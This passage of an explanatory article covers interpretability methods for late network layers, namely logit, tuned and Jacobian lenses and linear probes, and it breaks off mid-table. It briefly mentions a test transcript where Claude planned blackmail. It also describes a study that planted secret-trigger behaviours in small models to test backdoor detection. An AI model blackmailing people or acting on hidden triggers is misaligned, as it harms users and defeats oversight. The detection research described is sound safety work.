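# What the last layers of neural networks encode, and whether they hold knowledge that humans lack

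## What are the last layers of a neural network, and what might they hold?

An artificial neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable constants, called weights. It computes in layers. The first layer turns the input, a list of numbers, into a new list, each later layer transforms the list it receives, and the last layer produces the output, such as a label for a photograph, a chess move or a guess at the next word of a text. During training, a program compares the network's outputs with the desired ones over many examples and repeatedly adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. Engineers don't specify what the middle layers should compute, so researchers in the field of interpretability study trained networks to find out.

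The list of numbers at a given layer is the network's representation of the input at that point, which many authors call an "activation". Researchers can record every number exactly, but it is hard to work out what the numbers stand for. The layers nearest the output are an obvious place to start, because everything the network outputs has to pass through them, and because a short calculation is enough to turn their contents into something a person can read.

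### From prompt to prediction

Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on transformers, a type of network that predicts text one token at a time. A token is a word or a piece of a word from a fixed vocabulary. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes how a transformer processes a prompt. Suppose the prompt is "The capital of France is" and each word is one token. The model looks up each token in an embedding matrix, which has one row of numbers per vocabulary entry. This gives five vectors, and the fifth carries little more than the fact that its token is "is".

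Each of these vectors is the start of a residual stream, the running vector at a token position to which every layer adds its result. The picture owes much to Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. They put the length of the vector at hundreds of numbers in small models and tens of thousands in large ones. A layer has two parts:

- The attention block moves information between positions. At the position of "is", it computes a weight for every position up to and including that one, takes a weighted sum of (linearly transformed) vectors from those positions, and adds the sum to the stream. Information about France reaches the end of the prompt by this route.
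- The feed-forward block works on each position alone. It multiplies the vector by one matrix, applies a nonlinear function to each resulting number, multiplies by a second matrix and adds the result to the stream. One common reading treats the first matrix as a set of pattern detectors and the second as a record of what to add when a pattern turns up.

Write $h_0$ for the embedding at a position, $a_\ell$ and $f_\ell$ for what the attention and feed-forward blocks of layer $\ell$ add there, and $L$ for the number of layers (96 in GPT-3). Then the vector after the last layer is

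$$h_L = h_0 + \sum_{\ell=1}^{L} (a_\ell + f_\ell).$$

Two steps remain. A normalisation brings the vector to a standard scale. Then the model multiplies it by the unembedding matrix $W_U$, which has one row per vocabulary token. The dot product of the vector with the row for "Paris" is the logit of "Paris", its raw score. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total:

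$$p = \mathrm{softmax}(W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(h_L)).$$

The probabilities depend only on the differences between logits. If the logit for "Paris" is 3 higher than that for "Lyon", "Paris" is $e^3$, or about 20, times as probable. A program then picks a token, appends it to the text and runs the model again. Each run from input to output is called a forward pass.

Over the forward pass, the vector at the fifth position changes from representing "is" to representing what comes after "is". For this reason, Elhage and colleagues warn against thinking of unembedding as embedding in reverse. In a transformer with no layers, the embedding goes straight to the unembedding, and together the two matrices can at best reproduce how often one token follows another, such as how often "Obama" follows "Barack".

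Because the final vector is a sum, multiplying it by $W_U$ gives the same result as multiplying each term and adding the results. So, as Ferrando and colleagues show, every block contributes directly to every logit (the normalisation complicates this, but for a given input it amounts to little more than a common rescaling). A block in layer 5 can raise the score of "Paris" independently of layer 90. What a block adds also stays in the stream unless a later block subtracts it, and Elhage and colleagues saw hints that some neurons and attention heads do this. The final vector therefore contains everything the blocks have added that hasn't been cancelled, and the last layer's output is only one term in the sum.

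Some recent models don't simply add up the outputs of their layers. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the technical report on a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes a stream several vectors wide, with learned matrices that mix those vectors between layers. Kimi (2026) built its Kimi K3 model on Attention Residuals, which replace the fixed sum with a mixture of earlier outputs with learned weights (*Low-Rank Attention Residuals*, 2026). The final vector in these models still combines the work of earlier layers, but some contributions may be weakened.

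### Where the last layers begin

Nothing in a language model's architecture separates the last layers from the rest. In a 96-layer model, for example, layer 60 has the same parts as layer 96. Depending on the study, "last layers" can mean the final vector alone or roughly the last fifth of the network.

Lombardo, Trimigno and Cagnoni (2026), in *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models*, used data to locate where the last layers begin. At every layer of eight models, they trained a linear correction to turn that layer's vector into the model's eventual prediction as accurately as possible. They then measured how closely the directions the correction depends on at one layer match those at the next. This similarity rises with depth, stays nearly flat and then falls. The falling part covers about 21% of the depth on average, plus or minus 9 points. It has hardly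 any more layers in deeper models, so its share shrinks, and a fixed percentage would be a poor definition of the last layers. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a study of Anthropic's Claude models, instead places the border where words for intermediate ideas give way to the coming token, which happens only a few layers from the end. The two results don't conflict, since they measure different things, but a claim about "late layers" in one study doesn't automatically apply to those in the other.

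The last layer of an image classifier is less open to argument. A stack of layers turns the pixels into a vector, and a final linear layer multiplies that vector by a matrix with one row per class. This is the same arithmetic as unembedding, with a class such as "tabby cat" in place of a token such as "Paris". The last-layer representation usually means the vector that enters this multiplication. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of interpretability by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), Zeiler and Fergus reported in 2014 that the early layers of such a network detect edges, while deeper ones respond to increasingly complex patterns.

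AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that learned chess by playing against itself, has a neural network with a shared trunk and two separate heads. According to *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (2021), each trunk layer holds 256 numbers for every square of the board, 16,384 in all. Both heads take the trunk's last representation as input. The policy head computes a probability for every possible move, and the value head computes a single number that estimates who is going to win. *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023) counts 19 blocks in the trunk, then numbers the value head's layers 20 to 22 and the policy head's layers 23 and 24. (The 2021 paper counts 20 trunk layers.) Layers 22 and 23 are therefore on separate branches, even though their numbers are consecutive. "The last layer" of AlphaZero can mean the end of the trunk, which both outputs depend on, or a layer inside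 one head, which affects only that head's output.

### How training shapes the final vector

Training acts on the final vector more directly than on any other. Suppose the training text continues "The capital of France is" with "Paris". The error is then $-\log p(\text{Paris})$. Let $z$ be the normalised final vector and $u_v$ the row of $W_U$ for token $v$. Differentiating the error gives

$$\frac{\partial\,\text{error}}{\partial z} = \sum_v p(v)\,u_v - u_{\text{Paris}}.$$

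Training moves against this gradient, pulling the final vector towards the row for "Paris" and away from the average of all the rows, with each row weighted by the probability the model currently gives its token. The final vector therefore has to express its answer by lining up with the right row.

The same error signal reaches an earlier vector only after passing backwards through all the layers in between. The vector can therefore be in any format that the later layers can convert before the output. A middle layer may hold "France" in a form that resembles no row of $W_U$.

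A middle-layer vector at the word "France" is available to the attention blocks at every later position, so training shapes it to help with predictions that may be many tokens ahead. The final vector at "France" has no attention block above it, so a standard language model uses it only to calculate scores for the token directly after "France".

The final vector may contain more than the next token. It has to produce a probability for every token in the vocabulary, and a full ranking of tens of thousands of candidates can carry a lot of information about the text that led to it. The vector could also hold content that the prediction doesn't need, because surplus content increases the error only to the extent that it disturbs the scores. Elhage and colleagues found that in models with long vectors, the unembedding interacts mostly with a rather small fraction of the dimensions. Leftovers from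 earlier layers could sit in the remaining dimensions with almost no effect on the error.

Some training objectives also cover more than the next token. *DeepSeek-V4* keeps an additional objective from its predecessor that trains the system to predict several tokens ahead. In AlphaZero, the trunk's last representation has to support both a policy and a value. *AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games* (2026) gives the standard training loss, in which one term compares the policy with the move probabilities from a search through possible continuations, and the other compares the value with the actual result of the game.

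### Features and superposition

Researchers usually assume that a property or concept, such as "France", corresponds to a direction in the space of possible vectors, and they call this direction a feature. The dot product of a vector with the direction measures how strongly the feature is present. A space with $d$ dimensions has room for only $d$ directions at right angles to one another, but for vastly more that are nearly at right angles. According to the superposition hypothesis, networks use these extra directions to hold many more features than they have dimensions, though the features then interfere with one another somewhat. Elhage and colleagues calculate that halfway through a 50-layer transformer, the feed-forward neurons in the preceding layers outnumber the dimensions of the stream by about 100 to 1, and all of them communicate through that stream. Barez and colleagues still class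 superposition as a hypothesis. Its best-known symptom, single neurons that respond to several unrelated things, can also arise in networks with enough dimensions to give each feature its own. In practice, researchers can't label a representation entry by entry, so they search for directions instead, for instance with a probe (a small classifier that learns to predict a chosen property from the vector) or with a sparse autoencoder, which rewrites the vector as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary.

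### Decodable, used, expressed

Papers often report that a layer "encodes" some property X. The word covers three claims, and they need different evidence.

Information is *decodable* if a trained probe can recover it from the model's representation. *What do your logits know?* (2026) tested this for the noise level of an input. Probes did best on a layer near the middle of each model, but they typically did about as well on the last layer. This shows that the information survives to the last layer, but not whether the model's output depended on it.

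X is *used* if changing it changes the output. The Claude study tested this on the prompt about France, using a lens, a method that turns a representation into a ranked list of vocabulary tokens and supplies one direction for each token. In a band of intermediate layers, the study swapped the strengths of the "France" and "China" directions and left the rest of the vector alone. The model then completed the sentence with China's capital. The same swap also produced the answers for China on prompts about the country's language and continent. Such swaps don't always work. Across 192 trials with countries, months, animals and numbers, the expected answer ranked first in 76, and in 101 when the study doubled the strength of the change.

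X is *expressed* if it appears in the output. "Paris" is expressed when the model completes the original prompt.

A model can use a concept without expressing it. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 completes "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the word "spider" appears in the intermediate layers but in neither the prompt nor the answer. Exchanging "spider" for "ant" changes the answer from 8 to 6. A model can also express a concept without relying on the representation that the lens finds. On passages in Spanish, the lens finds the word "Spanish" about equally often whatever the model's task is. Exchanging it for "French" changes the answer when the model has to name the passage's language or a famous author who writes in it. But when the task is to continue the passage, the model still writes fluent Spanish, presumably because it gets the language from other directions that the exchange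 did not touch. Barez and colleagues make the general point that an intervention without effect cannot prove that a model ignores a piece of information, because the model may hold the same information twice.

To read what a final vector expresses, multiply it by the unembedding matrix $W_U$ and look at the highest-scoring outputs. It is an open question whether the last layers hold more than the coming output and, if they do, whether the model still uses that information or it is just left over. Another open question is whether these layers could hold something true, usable and new to every human being. Barez and colleagues allow for concepts that a network represents consistently but that people have no word for.

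## How can a late layer be translated into words?

The model's own unembedding matrix $W_U$ turns the final vector into a score for every token. A vector $h_\ell$ from an earlier layer has the same length, so a researcher can multiply it by $W_U$ too. But training forces only the final vector to be compatible with $W_U$, so the scores for an earlier vector may be meaningless. The three main methods for dealing with this problem, called lenses, differ in the correction they apply to $h_\ell$ before the unembedding.

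### The logit lens

The logit lens applies no correction. nostalgebraist (2020), in *interpreting GPT*, took vectors from the middle layers of OpenAI's GPT-2 and passed them straight to the model's final normalisation and unembedding:

$$\mathrm{LogitLens}(h_\ell) = \mathrm{softmax}(W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(h_\ell)).$$

The final vector is $h_\ell$ plus everything the remaining layers add. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues, 2023) points out that the logit lens sets those additions to zero. Its readout is therefore the prediction the model would make if every layer after $\ell$ added nothing.

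The largest GPT-2 has 48 layers, vectors of 1,600 numbers and a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. At the lowest layers the readouts were sometimes nonsense. Further up, tokens of the right part of speech or style appeared, and by the middle layers the model's final choice was usually among the top candidates. One test text was the abstract of the GPT-3 paper. After "an aut", the lens first completed the word as "autoreceptor" and only at higher layers as "autoregressive". After "175" it gave "million" and then a comma, which was also the model's final choice. The abstract has "billion" there, so the lens showed the model's prediction even though it was wrong.

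Some answers moved up the ranking only in the last few layers. For example, a passage about the word "plasma" repeated its own wording, so the next token plainly had to be "plasma" again, but that token stayed far down the ranking until then. The model must have kept some record of the word in earlier layers, but not in a form that ranked it near the top.

It is a little surprising that the logit lens works at all, because each layer could rotate the vector it receives and the next layer could compensate for the rotation. The model's output would be the same, but every intermediate readout would be gibberish. nostalgebraist gives two reasons why GPT-2 mostly doesn't do this. Each layer adds to its input instead of replacing it, so leaving the format alone is the easiest thing to learn. Training also usually includes weight decay, a penalty on large weights, which favours many small changes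 over one big one. These are only tendencies, and a small example shows what happens when they fail.

Suppose the vocabulary has three tokens, each vector has two numbers, and we ignore normalisation. For the prompt "The capital of France is", the vector at a middle layer is $(0, 2)$. The later layers swap the two coordinates by adding $(2, -2)$, so the final vector is $(2, 0)$.

| Token | Row of $W_U$ | Logit from $(0,2)$ | Probability | Logit from $(2,0)$ | Probability |
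|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris | $(1, 0)$ | 0 | 11.7% | 2 | 86.7% |
| Rome | $(0, 1)$ | 2 | 86.7% | 0 | 11.7% |
| the | $(-1, -1)$ | −2 | 1.6% | −2 | 1.6% |

The logit lens gives "Rome" a probability of about 87% when applied to the middle vector, although the model's final output gives "Paris" about 87%. The middle vector already determines the answer "Paris", but in coordinates that $W_U$ doesn't use, so the lens result doesn't show that the model switched from Rome to Paris. If the coordinates are swapped before the unembedding, the lens gives "Paris" 87%.

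Real models cause this kind of trouble. On GPT-Neo-2.7B, Belrose and colleagues got no interpretable predictions from the logit lens before layer 21. On two other models, BLOOM and OPT-125M, the top token in more than half the layers was often the input token itself, which is rarely a plausible continuation. They also found a steady bias towards certain tokens. To measure it, they averaged each token's probability over a large body of text, once for the lens and once for the model's real output, and computed the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the two averages:

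$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_v p(v)\log_2\frac{p(v)}{q(v)},$$

which is zero when the distributions are identical. For most layers of GPT-Neo-2.7B it came to 4 or 5 bits. The same measure between the final outputs of a small and a large model of the Pythia family is 0.0068 bits.

### The tuned lens

If the trouble is a change of coordinates, one remedy is to learn the change from data. The tuned lens of Belrose and colleagues gives every layer its own matrix $A_\ell$ and vector $b_\ell$:

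$$\mathrm{TunedLens}_\ell(h_\ell) = \mathrm{softmax}(W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(A_\ell h_\ell + b_\ell)).$$

The vector $b_\ell$ represents what the later layers add on average, which the logit lens wrongly sets to zero. The matrix $A_\ell$ converts the coordinates of layer $\ell$ into those of the final layer. In the Paris example, $A_\ell$ should be the swap matrix and $b_\ell$ should be zero.

Training starts from $A_\ell = I$, the identity matrix, which leaves a vector unchanged. It then adjusts $A_\ell$ and $b_\ell$ to minimise the KL divergence between the model's final distribution and the lens's distribution, while the model's weights stay fixed. Belrose and colleagues used 250 steps of about 262,000 tokens each. They trained the lens to match the model's prediction rather than the actual next token in the text. A correction trained on the actual next token could learn regularities of language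 that the model had not learned, and the readout would then reflect the lens more than the model.

Researchers tested the tuned lens on models of up to 20 billion parameters. It had a much smaller bias than the logit lens and predicted text better at every depth. A correction trained for one layer usually worked on neighbouring layers too, though somewhat less well. Corrections trained on LLaMA also worked without retraining on Vicuna, a chatbot made by training LLaMA further.

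Belrose and colleagues ran a causal test of whether the tuned lens relies on the same information as the model, since it could predict well without doing so. They searched for the directions in the residual stream whose removal most changed the lens's readout. Then they removed those directions from the model's own vector and let the forward pass continue. The directions that most influenced the lens also had a disproportionately large influence on the model's output.

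### The Jacobian lens

In July 2026 Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, derived the correction from the model itself, without fitting anything to its predictions. If someone changes $h_\ell$ at position $t$ by a tiny amount, the change travels through the remaining layers and shifts the final vector at that position and, through attention, at later positions $t'$. The Jacobian $\partial h_{L,t'}/\partial h_{\ell,t}$ is the table of all these sensitivities. Its entry in row $i$ and column $j$ is the rate at which number $i$ of the final vector changes with number $j$ of the earlier one. The lens uses the average of these tables over positions and texts:

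$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}_{t,\;t'\ge t,\;\text{prompt}}\left[\frac{\partial h_{L,t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right], \qquad \mathrm{JLens}(h_\ell) = \mathrm{softmax}(W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell)).$$

The computation goes as follows:

1. Run the model on a text of 128 tokens and store the vectors of all layers.
2. For each coordinate of the final vector, run one backward pass (the procedure that also supplies the gradients in training). It gives the derivative of that coordinate, summed over positions, with respect to every number in every earlier layer.
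3. Average the results over the positions in the text, and then over 1,000 texts resembling the model's training data.

This yields one square matrix per layer, and each readout then takes a single matrix multiplication. In the Paris example, the later layers only apply the swap, which is a linear map. The derivative of a linear map is the map itself, so $J_\ell$ is the swap matrix, and the lens gives "Paris" a probability of 87%.

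Averaging over many texts is meant to separate a vector's general effect from its effects in particular texts. A stronger representation of "France" may make "Paris" more likely in one text, "wine" in another and "Macron" in a third. Across all of them, it makes the word "France" more likely at some point. Gurnee and colleagues therefore interpret the top tokens as words that the vector disposes the model to say, now or later. The lens gave better results than the other two with as few as 10 texts, and using all 1,000 improved the results modestly.

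*A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*, which Anthropic invited an outside researcher to write, explains why later positions matter. In "Michael Jordan plays the sport of", the model retrieves facts about Jordan at the token "Jordan", before it is clear which fact will be needed. "Basketball" is very unlikely to be the next token there, but quite likely to appear soon. A lens built only on the next token is therefore unlikely to rank it high. In the tests, versions of the Jacobian lens restricted to the current position did only slightly better than the logit lens, and the reviewer attributes most of the full version's advantage to the later positions.

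*J-Space* (2026), an independent explainer, compares the two lenses on Google's 34-layer Gemma 3 4B, using the prompt "FACT: the animal that spins webs has". With the logit lens, the lower layers shown gave words such as "been", "not" and "a". "Spider" and "legs" appeared only after layer 26, and "eight" at layer 29. The Jacobian lens showed "spiders" at layer 21, ranked it first at layers 22 to 24, and then showed "legs" and "claws" at layer 25.

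### Why the lenses agree near the output

The logit lens is the special case of the Jacobian lens in which $J_\ell$ is the identity matrix $I$. Near the output this is almost true, and the reason lies in how layers add to the stream. If $D_k$ is the derivative of what layer $k$ adds, then (for a single position, leaving attention between positions aside)

$$\frac{\partial h_L}{\partial h_\ell} = (I + D_L)(I + D_{L-1})\cdots(I + D_{\ell+1}).$$

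At the last layer, no factors or attention blocks remain, so the product is $I$. A few layers earlier, the product has a few factors, each equal to $I$ plus a correction. The corrections accumulate further back, and $J_\ell$ may rotate, stretch and mix the coordinates so much that it barely resembles $I$.

Gurnee and colleagues measured how closely the lenses agree in Claude Sonnet 4.5 by comparing the directions that each lens assigns to tokens at every layer. They used cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. In the first third of the model, the directions of the Jacobian and logit lenses were nearly at right angles. Between 38% and 58% of the depth, the similarity rose to about 0.7, but the two lenses still rarely ranked the same token first. Their readouts converged over the following layers, and in the final few layers the directions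 and top tokens of all three lenses matched.

The agreement therefore follows from the mathematics and can't show that the last layers encode only the next token. At the last layer, all these lenses reproduce the model's output, and content that $W_U$ hardly responds to doesn't show up in the ranking. nostalgebraist expected the vectors to contain information that no list of token scores would reveal, and chose the word "lens" for that reason. Researchers use probes to look for such information.

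### The dispute over the tuned lens

The lenses disagree in the middle layers, and the tuned lens is the most disputed. Gurnee and colleagues report that it skips ahead to the final answer. When a prompt asks for the colour of the fourth planet from the Sun, the Jacobian lens gives "color", then "Mars", then "red" at successively higher layers. The logit lens gives "Mars" and "red" at the higher layers, but meaningless fragments before 58% of the model's depth. The tuned lens ranks "red" first from 38% onwards. In other examples it does list the intermediate word, but below predictions of the output.

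They then assembled six sets of prompts on which the model has to work out a known intermediate word that is neither in the prompt nor the answer. The Jacobian lens recovered these words best on all six sets, beating the logit lens modestly on two and substantially on the other four. The tuned lens came last, and it recovered almost nothing on the two sets where the token after the tested position was only a full stop or a line break. On two-step questions, removing the Jacobian lens's direction for the intermediate word also changed the model's output about twice as much as removing the direction from either of the other lenses.

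The case for the tuned lens rests instead on how closely it matches the model's final distribution. Gurnee and colleagues confirm that it does this better than the other two lenses at every depth. The Jacobian lens does worst, trailing even the uncorrected logit lens through most of the network. They consider this an advantage, since their lens isn't meant to anticipate the output. Belrose and colleagues, however, wanted to trace how a prediction forms from layer to layer, and for that purpose a lens should anticipate the output.

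A made-up example shows how both results can be right. Let $x$ measure how strongly a middle-layer vector represents "spider", and suppose $x$ is 0 in most texts and 1 in the rest. The later layers pass $x$ on unchanged as the score of "spider", and they add 3 to the score of "eight" when $x$ exceeds ½. At $x=1$ the final scores are 1 for "spider" and 3 for "eight". A straight line fitted to these data rises by 1 for "spider" and by 3 for "eight", so the fitted lens ranks "eight" first and predicts the output correctly. The derivative is 1 for "spider" and 0 for "eight" at both $x=0$ and $x=1$, because a tiny change in $x$ doesn't carry it past ½. A lens made from derivatives therefore ranks "spider" first, which matches the middle layer, where the model has represented "spider" but not yet computed "eight".

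The invited review makes the same argument in words: a fitted map includes associations that the model computes only later, while an infinitesimal change leaves the later nonlinear steps no room to act. The argument isn't watertight as it stands, because the two kinds of lens can coincide. Yan, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts*, treat the later vectors as a function $f$ of $h$ and apply integration by parts. If $p$ is the probability density of $h$, this gives

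$$\mathbb{E}[J_f(h)] = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[f(h)\,\nabla\log p(h)^\top\big].$$

If $h$ has a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution with mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$, then $\nabla\log p(h)$ equals $-\Sigma^{-1}(h-\mu)$, and the right-hand side becomes $\mathrm{Cov}(f(h),h)\,\Sigma^{-1}$, which is the slope of the least-squares straight-line fit. In this case, averaging the derivatives of $f$ gives the same matrix as this slope, however nonlinear $f$ is.

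This result does not apply to the spider example, because its $x$ takes only two values and so is far from Gaussian. The same is true of a feature that is absent from most texts and strong in a few. A fitted map can also differ from the derivative because, in a real transformer, the final vector depends on other positions as well as on $h$, and the contents of those positions are correlated with $h$. The map's estimate of the effect of $h$ includes some of their effect, whereas the derivative holds the other positions fixed. The tuned lens minimises an error in the next-token probabilities alone, so it would differ from the Jacobian lens even on Gaussian vectors.

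In the first third of Claude Sonnet 4.5, the tuned lens made better predictions than the logit lens because of its constant $b_\ell$. Its matrix $A_\ell$ was effectively the identity in those layers, and when Gurnee and colleagues removed $b_\ell$, its readouts became almost the same as those of the logit lens. Because $b_\ell$ is the same for every input, it can add only general information, such as a preference for common words, and the better predictions reveal nothing about the text at hand.

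The tuned lens is better for finding the layer from which the final prediction can be recovered. But when it gives "red" at 38% of the depth, this shows only that a map trained to find the answer can find it there. The model itself may not have worked out the colour yet. There is better evidence for using the Jacobian lens to find out whether it has, although the lens's developers designed the tests, which reward exactly the ability they built it to have.

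### What gets lost in translation

All three lenses describe a vector in single tokens, a point Barez and colleagues also stress. In a test transcript where Claude planned blackmail, the Jacobian lens showed the fragments "black" and "ext". For photosynthesis, it showed "phot". Across 126 prompts whose hidden intermediate concepts were one to four tokens long, its success rate fell sharply as the concepts got longer.

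Gurnee and colleagues tried two extensions. For the template lens, they had Claude write passages leading up to each of about 12,700 words and stopping just before it. They averaged the model's vectors at the ends of these passages and computed the direction that best distinguishes each word's average from the rest. This lens found "blackmail" and "photosynthesis" as whole words, and its success barely depended on word length. Swapping its direction for Tchaikovsky with the one for Beethoven changed the model's answer about the nationality of *Swan Lake*'s composer from Russian to German. But because the lens learns from contexts where a word is about to appear, it sometimes skips ahead as the tuned lens does. The other extension, the oracle lens, trains a second model to propose whole phrases whose directions together reconstruct the vector. On the blackmail transcript, it produced "blackmail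 him by revealing". Its phrases accounted for 31% of the variance (after rescaling) in vectors from Claude Haiku 4.5, but it requires much more computation than the other lenses.

Even with longer phrases, a lens can't name a concept for which people have no word, because the concept has no row in $W_U$ and no phrase on the list. Gurnee and colleagues report that they couldn't make sense of the top tokens at some layers and positions. They don't know whether these readouts are noise, pieces of concepts without a one-token name, or real content that they failed to recognise. Because a lens can't distinguish these possibilities, it is a poor tool for finding knowledge that is new to humans, unless that knowledge is a new combination of familiar concepts. Even then, the lens produces only a list, which may include "spider", "legs" and "eight" but doesn't show how they are related.

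Averaging over contexts also loses information, because $J_\ell$ is the same matrix for poems, program code and arithmetic, which the later layers process very differently. Yan and colleagues found that a small share of the pairs of positions $(t, t')$ accounts for most of the total sensitivity, and that the other pairs mainly add noise. They rebuilt the lens for Qwen3-8B from only the strongest pairs and counted the combinations of layer and position at which a known intermediate word was among the lens's top ten words. The average count was 18.7 with all pairs, 22.1 with the strongest 20% and 16.5 with the strongest 1%.

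The J++-lens, which Ayonrinde and Lindsey published later in 2026, goes further in this direction. Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026), in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, describe how it works. An algorithm sorts the vectors of a layer into eight clusters of similar ones and computes an average Jacobian $J_{\ell,i}$ for each cluster. The lens is then a weighted sum:

$$J^{++}_\ell = \sum_{i=1}^{8} w_{\ell,i}\,J_{\ell,i}.$$

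The weights, which can be negative, come from training on tasks with known intermediate steps, such as a question about the number of chambers in the organ that pumps blood. Clusters that give incoherent words end up with small or negative weights. The weighting makes the readouts cleaner but loses one advantage of the original lens, which could be used without specifying in advance what it should find.

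The remaining limitation is the linear approximation. A single matrix can't reproduce switches like the one in the spider example, and the error grows with the number of layers the matrix spans. Yan and colleagues found that in Qwen3-8B the error shrinks steadily towards the output. Readouts are therefore most reliable in late layers, while in roughly the first third of a model the Jacobian lens returns mostly noise. Gurnee and colleagues left open whether those early layers hold nothing that could be put into words or whether their lens fails there.

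*R-lens making J-lens more faithful on early layers* gives evidence that the lens is at least partly at fault. The R-lens changes how the backward pass computes derivatives and leaves the model's forward pass unchanged. It treats the divisor in each normalisation as a constant and the nonlinear function in the feed-forward block as multiplication by a fixed number. Where two branches are multiplied, it splits the credit evenly between them. These changes keep errors from building up over many layers. On a prompt about the country where sushi originated, the R-lens gave "Japan" at layer 2, while the Jacobian lens gave it at layer 14. At the word "Verona", the R-lens ranked "Italy" first around layer 5, where the Jacobian lens ranked it below 1,000th.

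An early "Japan" could be just an association with the word "sushi" that the model never uses. The R-lens developers tested this by removing the lens's direction for the intermediate word on 30 two-step questions. On nearly all the models they tried, accuracy dropped much more than when they removed the Jacobian or logit lens's direction, so the early content does seem to matter. The R-lens did not improve readouts on the smallest models. It differs from the Jacobian lens mainly in early layers, and most of the concepts it finds there also appear in the Jacobian lens at later layers. It therefore helps more with tracing when a concept arises than with detecting whether it is present.

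### Tests by other groups

*A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* reproduces the paper's main results on the open model Qwen 3.6 27B and finds the Jacobian lens useful for generating hypotheses about a model's behaviour. The reviewer expects the lens to miss some concepts and falsely detect others, and doesn't regard its directions as the only correct ones.

Petrowitsch and colleagues tested whether the lenses could reveal hidden behaviours that they had trained into copies of a small Qwen model, such as mentioning whales whenever the prompt contained a secret trigger. They decoded the differences between each altered model and the original, and looked for words that revealed the behaviour. When they decoded differences in the weights, the J++-lens ranked a revealing word in its top ten in 11 of 12 settings. The plain Jacobian lens improved the typical ranking of revealing words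 within single layers in 10 of the 12, but it also raised the same irrelevant tokens at many layers, so the ranking over all layers together rarely improved. When they decoded differences in the activations, the results were mixed, and a more elaborate correction wasn't always better, even on the same model. In one model trained to comply with harmful requests, the best-ranked revealing word came 1,540th with the logit lens, 3,731st with the J++-lens and 4,389th with the Jacobian lens.

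The lens also works in reverse, from words to directions. In *U-Space*, Braun, Loose and colleagues (2026) started with words for doubt and certainty and used the averaged Jacobian to find the matching directions inside three reasoning models. Pushing the models' vectors along these directions could make the models hesitate even over simple questions.

A direction that translates well into words may still work poorly for changing a model's answer. Wang and Reid (2026), in *Residual Streams Read, Recurrent States Remember*, fitted Jacobian lenses to Mamba models, which carry information forward in a running state instead of through attention. On two-step questions, they replaced the unstated intermediate concept. For example, they replaced Brazil with Mexico in a question about a country's language, where a successful edit would have produced "Spanish". With the editing method that worked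 best for making a model name a chosen concept, the models often answered with the inserted concept itself instead of reasoning from it. Most of these models had fewer than three billion parameters, so the result may be weak evidence about models the size of Claude, in which comparable replacements changed the answer in a good share of trials.

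## What does a probe on a late layer prove?

Researchers train a probe on the network's representations to look for properties that a lens may miss, such as the number of objects in an image or the part of speech of a word. In *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, Alain and Bengio (2016) described the procedure that researchers still usually follow.

### Training a probe

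1. Collect inputs with known labels, run the network on each one and store its vector $h$ at the chosen layer. The network's own weights stay fixed throughout.
2. Fit a linear classifier, $\mathrm{softmax}(Wh+b)$, which gives each label a probability. The fitting adjusts $W$ and $b$ to minimise $-\log p(\text{correct label})$. With two labels, this is logistic regression.
3. Measure the classifier's accuracy on inputs that played no part in the fitting.
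4. Repeat for the other layers and compare.

As in unembedding, each row of $W$ is a direction in representation space, here with one row per label.

Alain and Bengio trained probes on ResNet-50, an image classifier, to predict the class of the image. A probe on the raw input was wrong 99% of the time. The error was 94% after the first of the network's 16 blocks, 77% after the eighth and 31% after the last. The error rose at only one block, by one percentage point.

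The last block's output can't contain more information about the image than the first block's, because each block computes its output only from the previous block's. A linear probe measures how easily a simple classifier can use that information. Alain and Bengio compare a photograph of a lion with a printout of the bytes in the image file. The printout contains at least as much information, but only the photograph lets a person recognize the lion in time to run away. High accuracy at the last layer is expected when the labels are the network's own classes, because training fits that layer to a linear classifier. It is more interesting when the probe predicts a property that the network doesn't need for its output.

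### Has the probe learned the task itself?

A probe's accuracy depends on both the representation and what the probe learns from its training examples. Alain and Bengio probed a small digit-recognition network before training it. Its random layers reduced the probe's error from 8% to 2%, although the network hadn't learned anything about digits.

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, point out that if a representation preserves the whole input, a flexible enough probe with enough examples can learn any task from it. They proposed testing the probe on a control task as well. Their main example is part-of-speech tagging, where the real task assigns one of 45 tags to each word in a sentence. For the control task, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag, which it keeps wherever it appears. "Dog" might be a preposition everywhere. No language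 model can have learned these tags, so the probe has to recognise each word and memorise its tag. The probe's selectivity is then

$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy on the real task} - \text{accuracy on the control task}.$$

To see what this measures, suppose there are ten equally common tags. In a test text, 90% of the words each always have the same tag, and the other 10% are words like "love", which are nouns half the time and verbs the other half. Every word in the test text also occurs in the training text.

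- Representation A contains only the identity of the word. The probe memorises one tag per word and gets 90% plus half of 10%, or 95%, on the real task. On the control task it gets 100%, so its selectivity is −5 points.
- Representation B contains only the part of speech, and is right 95% of the time. The probe again gets 95% on the real task. On the control task, knowing that a word is a noun is no help with its random tag, so the probe gets about 10%. Its selectivity is 85 points.

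The accuracies are equal, but only B contains a result that the network has worked out from context. Hewitt and Liang's results for ELMo, a language model from 2018, lie between these extremes:

| Representation | Probe | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
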